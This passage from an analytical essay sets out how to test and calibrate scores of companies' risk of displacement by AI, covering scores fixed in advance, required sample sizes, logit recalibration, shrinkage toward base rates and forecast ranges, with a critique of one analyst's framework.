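The scores must be fixed before the outcomes are known. An analyst can publish every company's score on a set date, along with the formula, the list of companies and the definition of the event, and not change them afterward. Share prices meet this condition automatically, so the software sell-off will be a fair test of investors' forecasts.

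Barr plans something similar. He proposes fixing ranges for his parameters before looking at the data, predicting two years ahead for companies he didn't use to build the framework, and checking that the scores don't also "predict" an outcome that AI should hardly affect, such as capital spending. Fixing ranges is weaker than fixing values, because an analyst can still choose a value within the range after seeing the data. The parameters he names also don't include defensibility, which contributes most to the differences between companies in the ADRI.

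The number of companies matters at least as much as the design. The next table shows roughly how many firm-years are needed for an 80% chance of detecting that a stated 5% risk is wrong.

| True yearly risk of firms given 5% | Firm-years needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 185 |
| 7% | 1,030 |
| 6% | 3,900 |

Barr's 14 companies are far too few to test his probabilities. If none of them had a displacement event in a year, the true annual risk could still be as high as 19%. He proposes a panel of at least 100 companies with quarterly scores, but scoring companies more often doesn't produce more events. At his average score of 2.7, 100 companies would produce about three events a year. A common rule of thumb is to have ten events per estimated coefficient, so estimating separate effects for the gap, the speed of adoption and defensibility would take around eleven years. Rough scores for 2,000 companies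 would be more useful than careful scores for 100.

Even the figures in the table are optimistic, because they assume displacements are independent when a new model can harm every picture library in the same month. If companies come in industry groups of 50 and outcomes within each group have a correlation of 0.02, the required sample roughly doubles.

Once outcomes are known, recalibration can correct the probabilities. In the invented reliability table, multiplying by five was enough. With real data, an analyst would usually fit a logit on half of the companies, with the score as the only predictor, and check the result on the other half. If the coefficient on the score is close to zero, the score has no useful information and recalibration can't fix that. The general level of risk probably changes faster than the ranking of companies, so it may be best to estimate the level each year from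 recent events and the effect of the score from all years together.

Small groups need one more correction. Suppose 3 of 20 high-scoring companies suffer displacement in a year when the rate for all companies is 5%. The group's own rate is 15%, but one event fewer would have made it 10%. Mauboussin and colleagues give a formula for estimating a company's true skill from its results, and it works here too:

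estimate = overall rate + shrinkage factor × (group's rate − overall rate)

The factor runs from 0, where the estimate equals the overall rate, to 1, where it equals the group's own rate. If the analyst gives the overall rate the same weight as 60 companies, the factor for a group of 20 is 20 / (20 + 60) = 0.25 and the estimate is 5% + 0.25 × 10% = 7.5%. With 200 companies in the group, the factor rises to 0.77 and the estimate to 12.7%. The right weight for the overall rate depends on how much the groups' true rates differ, which the analyst can estimate once there are enough groups.

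People tend not to compare a case with similar past ones unless prompted. Mauboussin and colleagues describe an experiment in which private equity investors estimated the return on a deal they were considering, then recalled two similar past deals. They expected almost 30% from the new deal, against about 20% for the old ones, and more than 80% of those whose forecast was higher than the past returns lowered it when given the chance. The same habit could easily lead an analyst who has just spent a week studying one company's AI problems to overestimate the risk.

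The base rate should also come from comparable companies. The correlation between one year's operating margin and the next year's was 0.97 in consumer staples and 0.89 in energy, so a fall in margin that would be alarming at a soap maker may be routine at an oil producer.

Any probability should come with a range. If 6 of 100 similar companies suffer displacement in a year, the underlying risk could reasonably be from 2% to 13%, before allowing for changes in AI. Forecasters usually make their ranges too narrow. In 2016, the standard deviation of analysts' forecasts of three-year profit growth at about a thousand large companies was 19.2%, compared with 34.6% for actual growth rates since 1950. A lender deciding on a two-year loan should therefore check whether the loan still makes sense at 13% a year, not only at 6%.
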